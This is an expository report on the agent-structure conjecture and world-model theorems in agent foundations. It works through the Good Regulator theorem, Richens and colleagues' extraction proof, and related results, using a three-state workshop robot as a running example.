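# Open gaps between world-model theorems and the agent-structure conjecture

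## What the agent-structure conjecture says

The agent-structure conjecture is that a system which behaves like an agent is probably built like one. Roughly, a system behaves like an agent if it steers events towards some outcome in a wide range of circumstances. It is built like one if it contains a model of the world, a process that plans with the model, and some representation of what the system values. The conjecture comes from agent foundations, a small branch of AI safety research in which researchers try to work out mathematically what an agent is.

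Researchers in the field care about the conjecture because it is easy to watch what an AI system does but hard to read its internals. According to *Agent structure problem*, a short statement by the research group Dovetail, if the conjecture is mostly true, observing a system from the outside is enough to put a bound on how agent-like it is. If the conjecture is false, some systems can perform reliably across many environments without being agents, and Dovetail expects such systems to be less dangerous.

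Between 2024 and 2026, several researchers proved theorems that sound close to the conjecture but are about an agent's choices rather than its internal mechanisms. They showed that if an agent does well enough on enough tasks, its choices must contain the information needed to predict its environment. Much of the later work starts from the version proved in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025).

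### A robot with three places to be

Picture a robot in a workshop. It is always in one of three places, the Dock, the Bench or the Ditch, and at every tick of the clock it takes one of two actions, Fast or Slow. Fast usually gets it from Dock to Bench, or back, in a single tick, but three times in ten it lands the robot in the Ditch, where Fast only spins the wheels. Slow never puts the robot in the Ditch and can get it out again, but often leaves it where it was. The chances of each next place are:

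| From | Action | to Dock | to Bench | to Ditch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | Fast | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Dock | Slow | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Bench | Fast | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Bench | Slow | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ditch | Fast | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ditch | Slow | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

This is the robot's environment, an example of a controlled Markov process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a fixed transition probability P that taking action a in state s leads to state s'. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. The definition includes no reward. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) uses a process of the same size as its illustration, and its way of counting applies here. Each row sums to one, so two numbers determine a row, and twelve determine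 the whole environment.

A policy is the rule that maps what the robot has seen to its next action. The robot has two choices in each of three places, so there are only eight policies that use just its present place and no randomness. Eight policies cannot distinguish all the settings of twelve continuous numbers, which is one reason Richens and colleagues study goal-conditioned policies. Such a policy also takes a goal as input, so a single policy specifies how to act for every goal it could be given.

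Richens and colleagues build goals from basic goals. A basic goal is a set of desired states or state-action pairs to be reached now, at the next step, or eventually. Basic goals can be put in sequence ("the Bench, then the Dock, then the Bench again"), and the goal depth n is the number of sub-goals in the sequence, which is three here. Goals can also be alternatives, where meeting either one is enough. In their example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and raise the alarm, and has to weigh which is more likely to work.

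*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) defines a policy's regret on a goal as 1 − V/V*, where V is the probability that the policy achieves the goal and V* is the highest probability any policy could reach. Suppose the robot has two errands, both starting at the Dock. The hurried errand is to be at the Bench on the next tick, and the patient errand is to be there eventually. Always choosing Fast succeeds at the hurried errand with probability 0.7, which is the best any policy can do, so its regret there is 0. It also succeeds at the patient errand with probability 0.7, because under this policy the robot never leaves the Ditch once it is there. Always choosing Slow is certain to reach the Bench eventually, so on the patient errand its regret is 0 and the regret of always choosing Fast is 0.3. On the hurried errand, always choosing Slow succeeds with probability 0.4, so its regret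 is 1 − 0.4/0.7, or about 0.43.

Richens and colleagues bound the worst regret over all goals, written δ, and Nayebi bounds the average regret, written δ̄. On these two errands, the always-Fast policy has δ = 0.3 and δ̄ = 0.15. A goal-conditioned policy that picks Fast for the hurried errand and Slow for the patient one has no regret.

### Same behaviour, different machinery

Suppose two engineers each build that last robot. One gives it a two-line list that assigns Fast to hurried errands and Slow to patient ones. The other stores the table above in the robot's memory, along with a program that calculates each action's chance of success and picks the action with the higher chance. Nobody could tell the two robots apart by watching them run their errands.

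Dovetail's *Behavior versus structure* defines behaviour as the function from observations to actions, which is a set of input-output pairs, and structure as the mechanism that produces the outputs. Two programs can have the same behaviour and different structure. Dovetail's examples are x + x and 2x, and quicksort and bubblesort, which put any list into the same order by different steps. Every function that a computer can compute has infinitely many programs that compute it. Length and running time are properties of these programs and not of the function, though the function may have a shortest or fastest program.

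The difference matters when circumstances change. Suppose someone spills oil on the workshop floor, and Fast now reaches the Bench only two times in ten. Once the planning robot's stored number changes to 0.2, it switches to Slow for the hurried errand, because Slow's 0.4 is now higher. The robot with the list goes on choosing Fast until an engineer rewrites the list. Dovetail cares about structure because good behaviour on the inputs somebody happened to try may not carry over to other inputs, and having the structure of an agent would make it carry over.

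### Three things called a world model

Researchers use the term "world model" for at least three things, and the robot can have any one of them without the other two.

A transition predictor approximates the transition probabilities with bounded error. For example, a table that lists 0.68 where the true probability is 0.7 would qualify. This is the usual sense in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and reward, and Richens and colleagues adopt it. The policy only has to determine the numbers, which need not be stored as a table anywhere.

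A state representation is a part of a system that tracks the current state of the world. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of neural networks, often mean this by "world model", for instance when they read a board position from the activity of a game-playing network. A robot with a broken camera might keep a note in memory, "probably in the Ditch". The note contains nothing about what Fast or Slow would do next.

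A planning component is a part that the system consults when it chooses. The second engineer's robot has one, and we can test for it. If we change 0.7 to 0.2 in the robot's memory without changing the workshop, the robot acts differently.

The agent-structure conjecture requires a planning component, but the theorems establish only a transition predictor, which this report calls a "world model" from here on. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that they prove the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. Harwood and colleagues treat the world-model question as one part of the agent-structure problem. They set architecture aside and ask only how much information a policy holds.

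### The Good Regulator theorem

Attempts to prove something like the conjecture predate the modern theorems. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that anything that controls a system must model it. In their setting, the system is in some state S, the regulator makes a response R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. Regulation succeeds when the entropy of Z, a measure of how widely the outcomes spread, is as small as possible.

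The proof is by contradiction. If an optimal regulator mixed two responses that lead to different outcomes in some state, then shifting a little probability from one response to the other, in whichever direction makes the chances of the two outcomes more unequal, would lower the entropy, so the regulator would not be optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore randomise only between responses that lead to the same outcome. Without that randomness, it is a function from states to responses, and Conant and Ashby count a regulator of this kind as a model of the system. They add that other optimal regulators may exist which are not models, and call those unnecessarily complex.

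The theorem's definition of a model is too broad. If the workshop floor is tilted so that Slow brings the robot back to the Dock from anywhere, a policy of always choosing Slow produces the same outcome every time. The entropy is then zero, so no regulator can do better. The policy is also a function from states to responses, since it maps Dock, Bench and Ditch to Slow. It therefore counts as a model of the workshop under the theorem, even though its response is the same in every state. Richens and colleagues raise the same objection and do not treat a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model. Minimal entropy also doesn't depend on which outcome occurs. A commenter on a later repair of the theorem imagined a regulator that could guarantee only streets full of rubbish, and that counted as good because it guaranteed this outcome by doing nothing.

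Whether constant policies fail depends as much on which goals are chosen as on how long those goals are. Nayebi attributes the problem to short horizons, saying that constant policies can be good enough for immediate control but fail once a task takes several coordinated steps. This is right for the goals in Nayebi's proof, which make the agent bet at the outset on how often a given transition will happen, but not for multi-step goals in general. On the level floor, for example, always-Slow is certain to visit the Bench, then the Dock, then the Bench again, and it would complete thirty such visits as surely as three.

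*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), by John Wentworth, an independent researcher on agent foundations, proposes the best-known repair. In its set-up, information arrives in two rounds. After the first round, the regulator must choose what to store, using as little memory as possible. The second round then determines which of many games it has to play. For example, the robot might look around the workshop in the morning and learn only in the afternoon which errand it has. If any two different beliefs about the system call for different play in at least one game, then an optimal regulator with minimal memory must store exactly the probability distribution over system states given the first-round information. This improves on the 1970 theorem because it constrains what the regulator stores as well as what it does. But it requires only a representation of the system's state, not a predictor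 of its transitions, and part of the structure is assumed, since Wentworth starts with a separate memory and then proves what it must contain.

A later extension, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2025), returns to entropy and lets the regulator see only part of the situation, while allowing chance to affect the outcome. A regulator that minimises entropy without needless randomness is still a function of what it sees, and it responds the same way to any two observations that support the same beliefs about the system. Harwood notes that this function may give one response to every observation, and that the result is behavioural. Like the original theorem, it constrains the inside of a regulator only by requiring it to produce the right responses.

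### From a question to a research problem

On 23 August 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. The question is the earliest entry in *Agent-Structure Problem*, an index page on LessWrong, the forum that hosts much of this discussion. Garrabrant thought the question was badly specified and mostly expected the answer to be no. The real task was to find definitions that make the answer yes, but not trivially so. The answer would trivially be yes if agent-like behaviour were defined as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce.

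Garrabrant's version is also broader than the later ones. A giant lookup table, which lists an action for every situation, might behave like an agent without doing any planning. Garrabrant did not accept the table as a direct counterexample, because perhaps only an agent could have found it among the useless tables. So the architecture may be in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to anyone's attention. Under that reading, a wasp that repeats one fixed routine could count as part of an agent that includes the evolutionary search that produced the routine.

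Wentworth turned the question into a research programme in September 2021. A selection theorem, in Wentworth's sense, is a result about what kind of agent passes a filter such as natural selection, neural network training, or the need to make a profit. Existing examples include the Good Regulator theorem and the coherence theorems, under which an agent that never accepts a set of bets that is certain to lose overall must act as though it maximised expected utility.

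A year later another researcher, Thomas Kwa, offered $5,000 for the theorem Wentworth wanted, and Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) described what would qualify. The theorem would assume that a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small share of their possible states, and conclude that the system very likely contains a world model and a search process. Both must be subsystems with narrow interfaces. The search process accepts a fairly broad range of problems and returns a plan for each. The world model takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. Apart from noise, nothing else passes between these parts and the rest of the system.

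Wentworth's conditions exclude most existing proofs. A proof that a system is behaviourally equivalent to one with a model doesn't count. Neither does a proof for a world without hidden state, which rules out the robot's workshop and the fully observed environments that Richens and colleagues use. The standard for a disproof is even higher, because it has to rule out every framework that plausibly fits the real world, while a proof can use any one of them.

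The word "robustly" came from the comments, where Wentworth agreed that the first statement had left it out by accident. Requiring robustness rules out some of the counterexamples that Alex Flint raised there. In one, a computer waits a day and then takes over thousands of others with a prepared exploit. The computer steers distant parts of the world without any model or planning of its own, but only until somebody patches the flaw. In Flint's harder case, a computer builds simple robots, keeps the designs that gathered the most of some resource that day, and makes more of those the next. The robots don't plan and the computer only ranks results, yet the whole system gets steadily better at its task. If it has a world model, the model is spread across the computer, the robots and the ground they work on. Robustness does not rule out this case, and Garrabrant's broad version might count it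 as an example rather than a counterexample.

### Altair's template

Alex Altair has given the problem its most mathematical form so far. In early 2024, Altair led a team of six working on it at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. The team found no theorem, and in April Altair published a post with what it calls a loose formalism.

The conjecture starts with a class of environments and a class of policies. A policy here includes an internal memory and a rule for updating it, because behaviour alone would have no structure to ask about. Each policy runs in every environment for t steps and gets one overall score. Two filters then narrow the class, and the first removes each policy whose score falls short of the ideal by more than δ, which here is a difference in score, not the ratio defined earlier. The second removes each policy whose description length, the number of bits needed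 to write it as a program, exceeds a limit ℓ (n in Altair's notation). This length filter is meant to remove lookup tables, which grow enormously as histories get longer. The limit must leave room for at least one real agent, or no good policy survives.

Now let struct be a function which gives every policy a number from 0 to 1, with 1 for an ideal agent and presumably 0 for a lookup table. Altair wishes for a function ε such that every policy π that survives the filters satisfies

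struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, ℓ),

where ε shrinks towards zero as the test gets harder. Someone who knew a network's size, how long it had run and how well it had done could then work out the least amount of agent structure it must contain. With ε fixed at 1 the inequality is true and worthless, so everything depends on the shrinking.

The limit as printed sends both t and δ to infinity, but the sensible reading is that t goes to infinity and δ goes to zero. Since δ is a shortfall, letting it grow admits worse and worse policies, until the claim covers short programs that achieve nothing. The error is probably left over from earlier notation, because the post first uses r, for required performance, where it later uses δ, and r still appears in one of the alternative limits.

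Even with this correction, the statement is strong. Only finitely many programs have ℓ bits or fewer, so if struct does not change with t, the limit can hold only if struct is exactly 1 for every such program that keeps passing no matter how long the run or how small the permitted shortfall. A single such program with a struct of 0.9 would make the statement false. Altair also lists weaker forms, including the claim that policies that do better than average have some positive amount of agent structure.

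The choice of environments matters just as much. Altair gives the example of a maze without loops, which a policy can always solve by following the left-hand wall. The workshop's equivalent is Always-Slow, a tiny program with no agent structure that never fails the patient errand and so passes any filter based on that errand alone.

Altair says this is not yet a conjecture. A conjecture has to be true or false, and most of the objects in this one, struct above all, have a type but no definition. Dovetail calls it a "pre-formal conjecture". Researchers have since proposed definitions of struct, but none is settled. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, a post from a Dovetail fellowship, gives a small result that completes a version of the template. Its policies are finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states, and the environment keeps growing. Any policy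 whose performance grows faster than that of every constant policy must contain at least two separate loops among its internal states, leading to different actions. This result derives structure from behaviour alone, though far less structure than a planner would have.

### Five claims between behaviour and structure

An ideal theorem would infer a mechanism from the kind of evidence people have about real systems. The world-model theorems instead assume an idealised competence and show that the policy contains information about the world. Closing this gap requires proving five separate claims, and proving any one would leave the other four open.

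1. The result still holds when the agent's competence is only approximate. Real systems have regret above zero, and a system with a low average may fail some goals completely.

2. It still holds when the agent faced only a few goals, or a few environments. Always-Slow is perfect on the patient errand whether Slow reaches the Bench four times in ten or once in ten, so its success on that errand does not reveal which.

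3. It still holds for agents with limited resources, which see only part of their world, remember a bounded amount and have little time to compute. The robot with the broken camera is such an agent.

4. Training put the model there. A theorem about every policy that meets some standard is silent on whether a given training method ever finds such a policy, and on what it finds along the way.

5. The model is a working part. It is possible to read the number 0.7 out of a robot's choices when nothing in the robot uses that number to choose. For the conjecture to be true of the robot, changing the model inside it would have to change what it does, by way of a planner and a representation of what it values.

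## What the main world-model theorem proves

Theorem 1 of *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) shows that if an agent does well enough on enough goals, an outsider can estimate the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices, to within a stated error. The paper is the conference version of *General agents contain world models*.

The agent in the theorem is a deterministic goal-conditioned policy, so it always takes the same action for a given history and goal. Two numbers set the standard it has to meet, a goal depth n and a failure rate δ, which is the worst-case regret defined earlier. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent must satisfy

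Pr(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × (the highest probability any policy could reach).

Then for every state s, action a and next state s', the policy determines an estimate P̂ of the transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The environment must be a controlled Markov process with finitely many states and at least two actions. It must also be stationary, meaning that P does not change over time, and communicating, meaning that from any state some sequence of actions has a chance of reaching any other. The agent must see the full state at every step. The robot's workshop meets all of these conditions. It is communicating even with the Ditch, because Slow eventually gets the robot out.

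### A goal with two ways to succeed

Suppose a worn wheel has raised the chance that Fast takes the robot from the Dock to the Ditch from 0.3 to 0.35, and an engineer wants to find the new number without looking inside the robot. The robot is standing at the Bench. The engineer picks a whole number k and gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

- choose Fast now, and then, in 20 trials of Fast at the Dock, land in the Ditch at most k times;
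- choose Slow now, and then, in 20 trials of Fast at the Dock, land in the Ditch more than k times.

The opening move only commits the robot to one alternative and contributes nothing to the trials. A robot that opens with Fast can no longer satisfy the alternative that begins with Slow, so the opening move is a bet on how often Fast leads to the Ditch. Goals of this kind are the proof's diagnostic goals.

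A diagnostic goal is built from sub-goals, like any other goal. The opening move is one sub-goal, and each trial adds two more. The first is to eventually be at the Dock and choose Fast, and the second is to be in the Ditch on the next tick (or, for a miss, anywhere else). A goal with N trials therefore has depth 2N + 1, which is 41 for 20 trials.

These goals are long when written out in full. "At most k landings" stands for a list of every qualifying pattern of landings and misses, and the two alternatives together cover all 2²⁰ patterns, a little over a million. Theorem 1 assumes competence at every goal up to depth n, however many alternatives the goal has, so it includes these goals. Richens and colleagues point out that the proof uses only a small subset of goals, one for each value of k.

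### The best chance on each side

After the opening move, the robot has little influence over the result. Only Fast at the Dock counts as a trial, and every trial ends in the Ditch with probability P, whatever happened before. The robot can choose its route back to the Dock, but the route doesn't affect the next trial, and a slow route carries no penalty because there is no deadline.

The robot can always get back for another trial. In a finite, communicating environment, every state has some action with a chance of bringing the agent a step closer to its target. An agent that keeps taking such actions, wherever it lands, reaches the target with probability 1. In the workshop, the robot can do this by choosing Slow everywhere except at the Dock. If the Ditch had no way out, the robot's first landing there would end the series of trials, and this part of the argument would fail.

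To show that no other policy does better, Richens and colleagues add an imaginary action that returns the agent to the Dock immediately. Adding an action cannot lower the best achievable probability of success. With this one available, the agent has no meaningful choices after its first action, and a given pattern with r landings has probability Pʳ(1 − P)ᴺ⁻ʳ. The policy described above achieves that probability without the imaginary action, so it is optimal.

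The number of landings, X, therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. A robot that opens with Fast succeeds with probability at most Pr(X ≤ k), and one that opens with Slow succeeds with probability at most Pr(X > k). The lemma behind this covers transitions between different states. Each row of the table sums to one, so the chance of staying put is one minus the sum of the other entries in the row.

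### Twenty trials at 0.35

With P = 0.35 and N = 20, the chance of exactly r landings is the number of ways to place r landings among 20 trials, times 0.35ʳ × 0.65²⁰⁻ʳ. For r = 7 this is 77,520 × 0.35⁷ × 0.65¹³, or about 0.184. Adding up such terms gives the chance of success on each side:

| k | At most k landings (open with Fast) | More than k landings (open with Slow) | Better opening |
|---|---|---|---|
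| 5 | 0.245 | 0.755 | Slow |
| 6 | 0.417 | 0.583 | Slow |
| 7 | 0.601 | 0.399 | Fast |
| 8 | 0.762 | 0.238 | Fast |

A robot with no regret opens with Slow for k up to 6 and with Fast from k = 7 onwards. The switching point, k*, is the first k at which it opens with Fast, so here k* = 7. The engineer's estimate is 7/20 = 0.35, which is exactly right.

The estimate is exact partly because 20 × 0.35 is a whole number. If P were 0.34 or 0.36, the robot would still switch at 7 and the estimate would still be 0.35. In general, the switching point k* of a robot with zero regret is a median of the binomial distribution, which differs from the mean, NP, by at most 1. So the estimate k*/N is off by at most 1/N.

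To switch at 6, the robot would have to open with Fast when k = 6, accepting a 0.417 chance when 0.583 was available, which is a regret of about 0.29. Switching at 8 would require a regret of about 0.34. A deterministic robot with δ = 0.2 therefore has to switch at 7, just like a perfect one. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, plots the same case for an agent that may randomise its opening move. For that agent, the same δ does not determine which opening is likelier at either k = 6 or k = 7, so the switch can come at 6, 7 or 8.

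### From the switching point to the bound

The general proof follows the same steps. If the agent opens with Fast at some k, its chance of success is at most Pr(X ≤ k), while the other opening offered Pr(X > k). An agent that meets the standard can do this only if

Pr(X ≤ k) ≥ (1 − δ) Pr(X > k).

Since the two probabilities sum to one, Pr(X ≤ k) must be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). By the same reasoning, an agent that opens with Slow at k must have Pr(X > k) at or above that value. The agent opens with Fast at k* and with Slow at k* − 1, so both of these hold:

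Pr(X ≤ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) and Pr(X ≥ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

When δ = 0, both right-hand sides are 1/2, so the switching point is a median. It can differ from the median if δ is positive, but not by so much that almost no probability lies beyond it.

To turn this into a distance, Richens and colleagues use the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. It states that any random quantity lands t or more standard deviations above its mean with probability at most 1/(1 + t²), and likewise below. If k* is t standard deviations from the mean, then 1/(1 + t²) must be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which rearranges to t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ). The standard deviation of X is √(NP(1 − P)), so

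|k* − NP| ≤ √( NP(1 − P) / (1 − δ) ).

Dividing by N bounds the error of the estimate k*/N by √( P(1 − P) / (N(1 − δ)) ). The last step replaces the number of trials N with the goal depth n. Since n = 2N + 1, we substitute N = (n − 1)/2, which produces the factor of 2 in the theorem.

For P = 0.5, n = 50 and δ = 0.04, the bound is √(0.5/(49 × 0.96)), or about 0.10. If δ rises to 0.9, so that the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, the bound is still about 0.32.

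Such a poor agent still reveals something because, far from the median, the wrong opening rarely succeeds. A depth of 50 has room for 24 full trials. With P = 0.5 and k = 8, the chance of at most 8 landings is 0.076 and the chance of more than 8 is 0.924. Choosing the smaller chance would give the agent less than a tenth of the best achievable success, so even this agent has to choose correctly.

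The bound is also looser than necessary, because Chebyshev's inequality holds for every distribution and does not use the binomial's shape. In this example, direct calculation over the 24 trials shows that an agent with δ = 0.04 must switch at exactly 12, so its error is zero, not 0.10. With δ = 0.9 it can switch anywhere from 9 to 15, an error of at most 0.125. For small δ and large n, Richens and colleagues use the normal approximation to the binomial to derive a better rate, with error of order δ/√n + 1/n.

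The bound also depends on P, the number the engineer is trying to find. Someone who knows nothing about P has to assume the worst case, P = 0.5. The bound is zero when P is 0 or 1, because no agent with δ below 1 bets on something impossible. But with 20 trials and no regret, every P up to about 0.034 gives an estimate of 0, so that estimate does not show that a transition is impossible.

### The extraction procedure

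The proof also gives an algorithm. For each transition, the algorithm queries the policy for its first action at each k, finds where that action switches, and computes the estimate. It uses only the first action, so the trials don't need to be run.

With 20 trials this takes 20 questions per transition, because at k = 20 the robot has only one sensible opening. Twelve numbers determine the workshop, so 240 questions recover the whole table. Richens and colleagues note that a binary search, which halves the range of k with each question, is much quicker. It needs about five questions per transition, or 60 in all.

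The printed algorithm differs slightly from the proof of the bound. It starts its search at k = 1 and returns (k* − ½)/N, which gives 0.325 in the worked case. It never returns exactly 0 or 1, so it cannot meet the bound for an impossible or certain transition. The stated bound applies to the estimate k*/N, with a search that starts at k = 0.

Richens and colleagues also give a simpler algorithm, with a weaker guarantee, and use it in their experiments. It replaces the million patterns with two unbroken runs. The engineer first asks the agent one question about a single trial to establish whether P is above or below a half. If it is above, the engineer asks the agent to choose between N successes in a row and k failures in a row, and increases k until the agent chooses the successes. The estimate is the value of P that solves Pᴺ = (1 − P)^(k* − ½).

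In the original workshop, before the wheel wore, the true probability of moving from Dock to Bench by Fast is 0.7. The probability of 20 successes in a row is 0.0008, which is lower than that of five failures in a row but slightly higher than that of six. The agent therefore switches at k = 6, and solving the equation gives an estimate of 0.711.

Even the best policy achieves that last goal less than once in a thousand attempts. The theorem's standard is relative to the best achievable result, so an agent can meet it and still fail nearly every time. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, notes that the accuracy guarantee covers agents that usually fail.

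### Agents that look one step ahead

Theorem 2 shows that some optimal agents have no world model. It concerns what Richens and colleagues call myopic agents, which pursue only immediate outcomes, such as being at the Bench, or at either the Bench or the Ditch, on the next tick.

The robot only has to know which action is more likely to take it to each set of target places to be optimal for every goal of this kind. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have identical effects. Every choice is equally good for every immediate goal, so any list of choices is optimal whatever the shared transition probabilities are. A myopic agent's choices are therefore compatible with any value of a given transition probability from 0 to 1.

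This construction relies on ties between actions, but the conclusion doesn't need them. Compare the original workshop with an altered one in which Fast and Slow do almost the same thing at the Dock:

| Workshop | Action at the Dock | to Dock | to Bench | to Ditch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fast | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Original | Slow | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Altered | Fast | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
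| Altered | Slow | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In both workshops, Fast is strictly better for reaching the Bench, the Ditch, or either of them, and Slow is strictly better for every target that includes the Dock, except the trivial target of all three places. The same myopic policy is therefore optimal at the Dock in both workshops, even though Fast reaches the Bench 70% of the time in the original and less than 10% of the time in the altered version.

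A myopic policy still shows that Fast is at least as likely as Slow to reach the Bench, which rules out many combinations of the two probabilities. But it cannot bound either probability by itself, and a world model in the theorem's sense requires a separate bound on each.

For an immediate goal, the agent compares two unknown probabilities, the chance under Fast and the chance under Slow, whereas for a diagnostic goal it compares one unknown probability with a known fraction, roughly k/N. The engineer can adjust this fraction until the agent's choice flips. Theorem 2 does not cover the goals in between, such as reaching the Bench eventually or maximising a single reward over time.

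### What "contain" means

The theorem is that one fixed procedure turns any policy into a table of transition probabilities, and that whenever the policy meets the standard in some environment, the table matches that environment to within the bound. Levine also reads it as showing that the policy alone determines the transition probabilities. This is a narrower claim than the paper's titles could suggest. The conference version has "need" in its title where the later version has "contain", and either word could imply that the agent has a model stored inside it.

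Equivalently, no single policy can be competent in two environments that differ by much. Suppose the robot faces the diagnostic goal with k = 10. In a workshop where Fast leads from the Dock to the Ditch with probability 0.35, opening with Fast succeeds 95% of the time. In one where the probability is 0.7, it succeeds 5% of the time. To do well, the robot has to open with Fast in the first workshop and with the other action in the second, but at the opening move it has seen nothing that could tell it which workshop it is in. The standard therefore also excludes an agent that starts out ignorant and learns by trial and error, because it has to choose its opening action before it has learned anything.

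Harwood and colleagues add that an outsider can extract the model only if they have the policy and know that it performs well. Without that knowledge, the engineer could still compute 7/20 from the robot's answers but would have no reason to think this number describes the workshop.

The theorem holds however the robot produces its answers. The robot could just follow a list with the entries "Slow for k from 0 to 6, Fast for k from 7 to 20", plus similar entries for every other goal. The number 0.35 isn't on the list, but anyone can compute it from the list, and that is enough for the policy to contain it.

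Richens and colleagues leave open whether the agent plans with the model, and they make no claim about what the agent knows in a philosophical sense. Their proof covers only fully observed environments, and they say it is unclear what an agent that sees only part of its environment would have to learn about the rest.

They also point out that the procedure can underestimate an agent's world model. A robot with a perfect map in memory but a faulty planner might fail its goals so badly that the theorem guarantees nothing about its model.

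Some of their summaries, taken literally, claim more than the proof supports. The abstract of *General agents need world models* states that a capable agent "must have learned" a predictive model, its lay summary concludes that there is "no capability without understanding", and a conference poster by Richens, Abel and colleagues contains the line "Agents = World models". The proof starts from a finished policy and involves no training, so it applies equally to a policy learned from experience and to a list written by an engineer who already knew the workshop, in which case the understanding was the engineer's.

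The theorem does support the claim that the policy must contain certain information about the environment, whatever process produced it, because a policy without that information would fail some of the goals. Levine similarly notes that an earlier theorem of the same type, on agents that cope with changed environments, leaves open how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally.

### Accurate beliefs and merely consistent ones

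Long before these theorems, economists and statisticians were inferring beliefs from choices, using results known as representation theorems. The statistician Leonard Savage published the best known of these in 1954. He proved that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms of consistency, the person chooses as if maximising expected utility, for some utility function and some set of probabilities. The probabilities represent the person's beliefs, but the theorem doesn't require them to be accurate.

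Suppose the robot's software wrongly puts the chance that Fast leads from the Dock to the Ditch at 0.9, and the robot makes perfectly consistent choices on that basis. A representation theorem would attribute the belief 0.9 to it, which correctly describes the robot's belief even though the true chance in the workshop is 0.35. The extraction procedure would also return 0.9, because the robot would switch at 18 out of 20. But Theorem 1's guarantee wouldn't cover that number, because the robot fails the standard. With k = 12, for example, it would bet on more than 12 landings and succeed less than 1% of the time, when the other bet succeeds 99% of the time.

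Richens and colleagues give the more extreme example of a policy that picks actions at random. It may be possible to assign beliefs and a utility function even to this policy, but nobody would conclude that choosing at random requires knowledge of the world. They also describe a variant of their theorem that recovers an agent's own model instead of the true one, but this variant assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it.

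Their theorem also avoids the difficulty, noted by Levine, that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a model with a goal. If a robot never uses Fast, the reason may be that its stored estimates for Fast are too pessimistic, or that its designers set a large penalty for landing in the Ditch. In Theorem 1 the engineer chooses the goal, so only the model is left to find. Richens and colleagues see finding the model as the third of three related problems. Planning finds a policy from an environment and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning finds a goal from an environment and a policy, and the extraction procedure finds an environment from a goal and a policy.

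The theorem yields true information about the environment only because it assumes the agent succeeds there. That assumption is much harder to check than consistency, which an observer can test from the agent's choices alone. To test whether an agent comes within δ of the best achievable result on a diagnostic goal, the observer has to know the best achievable result, which depends on P. Watching the agent attempt the goal would help, but someone who watched 20 trials of Fast at the Dock could count the landings directly, without relying on the agent's judgment.

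Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) run into this problem in *World Models in Pieces*. Their procedure for certifying that an agent's implied model is accurate for a particular transition needs the true probability of that transition as an input. They also prove that where an agent is not certified this way, any model fitted to its behaviour must differ from the true dynamics by more than a trivial amount. So an engineer who doesn't already know the workshop needs some other reason to trust the robot, such as a good record on errands whose best achievable success rate is known.

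## Agents that are only approximately optimal

Theorem 1 lets an agent fall short of the best policy, but it applies the same limit δ to every goal up to depth n. If an agent is certain to fail at one goal that some other policy could achieve, its δ is 1. The theorem's bound has 1 − δ in the denominator, so at δ = 1 it places no limit on the error.

Sometimes one mistake is that damaging. Suppose the robot with the worn wheel answers the engineer perfectly for every k from 1 to 20, but a fault makes it open with Fast when k = 0. It then succeeds only if none of the 20 trials ends in the Ditch, which has probability 0.65²⁰, or about 0.0002, so its regret on this goal is 0.9998. The extraction procedure looks for the first k at which the robot opens with Fast, so it returns 0, although the true probability is 0.35.

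The proof uses only the diagnostic goals, so mistakes on other goals don't make the engineer's estimate worse. But if the robot handles all the diagnostic goals correctly and cannot complete some unrelated errand, its δ is still 1, and Theorem 1 as stated guarantees nothing.

Lu and colleagues prove that if a deterministic policy looks only at the goal and the present state, and is not already optimal, then for any worst-case limit δ below 1, its regret exceeds δ on some goal. The result depends on the policy's lack of memory. A robot without memory must fail if it is told to choose Fast at the Dock now and Slow there later, because it always makes the same choice at the Dock. A robot that tracks its progress can always succeed. The result does not show that worst-case competence is impossible in general, because an agent with memory could be optimal on every goal but one and fall slightly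 short there.

### Experiments with agents that fail completely

Richens and colleagues tested their procedure on agents that violate the theorem's assumption. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They then trained 110 agents on records of random actions, ten for each of eleven record lengths from 500 to 10,000 steps. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its record and planned with those estimates. They extracted a model from each agent's choices alone, using the simpler algorithm with two unbroken runs.

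Every agent had a regret of 1 on some goals at every depth tested, but the extracted models were still fairly accurate. To compare the agents, Richens and colleagues found the greatest depth n at which each agent's average regret stayed within 0.04. Across agents, the average error of the extracted models fell roughly as n^(−1/2), the same rate as the bound in Theorem 1.

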